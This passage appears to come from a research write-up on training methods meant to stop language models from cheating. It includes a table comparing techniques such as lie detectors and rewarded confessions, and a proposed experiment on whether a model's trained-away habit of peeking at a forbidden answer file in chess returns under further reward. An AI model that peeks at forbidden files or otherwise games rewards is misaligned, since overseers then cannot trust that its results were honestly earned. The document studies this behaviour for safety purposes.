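| Rewards from internal readings | yes, in a similar task | partly | yes | – |
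| Penalty on dependence on approval | one kind | – | yes | – |
| Lie detectors in training | depends on the detector and the training | – | yes | – |
| Capping | yes, after adjustment | – | no | – |
| Rewarded confessions | for reports only | – | yes | – |
| Training on written principles | mostly | – | yes | – |

Retargeting and Byrnes's plan don't appear because nobody seems to have tried either on a large network. The "partly" refers to chess, where the file would often have helped. The chess result isn't a clear pass because the model probably also failed often early in its arithmetic training, when the file would have helped just as much.

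The largest gap is whether a concept keeps governing behaviour after further training. There is reason to worry, because Zhao and colleagues' chat models still represented harm after such training, but the concept no longer governed what they did.

The forbidden file would make a good test of how firmly shaping holds. Suppose developers took a shaped model that peeks in 0.4 per cent of chess runs and kept training it on chess, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. About 12 per cent of groups of 32 runs would contain at least one peek (1 − 0.996³² ≈ 0.12). In those groups, peeking would earn more reward than the honest runs that failed, so it could become common again. The developers could count the updates this takes and compare the number with the arithmetic game, where ordinary training made peeking universal in about ten. They should also train a second copy on tasks that have no forbidden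 files. If peeking returned in that copy too, the shaping would be fragile even without a reward for undoing it.
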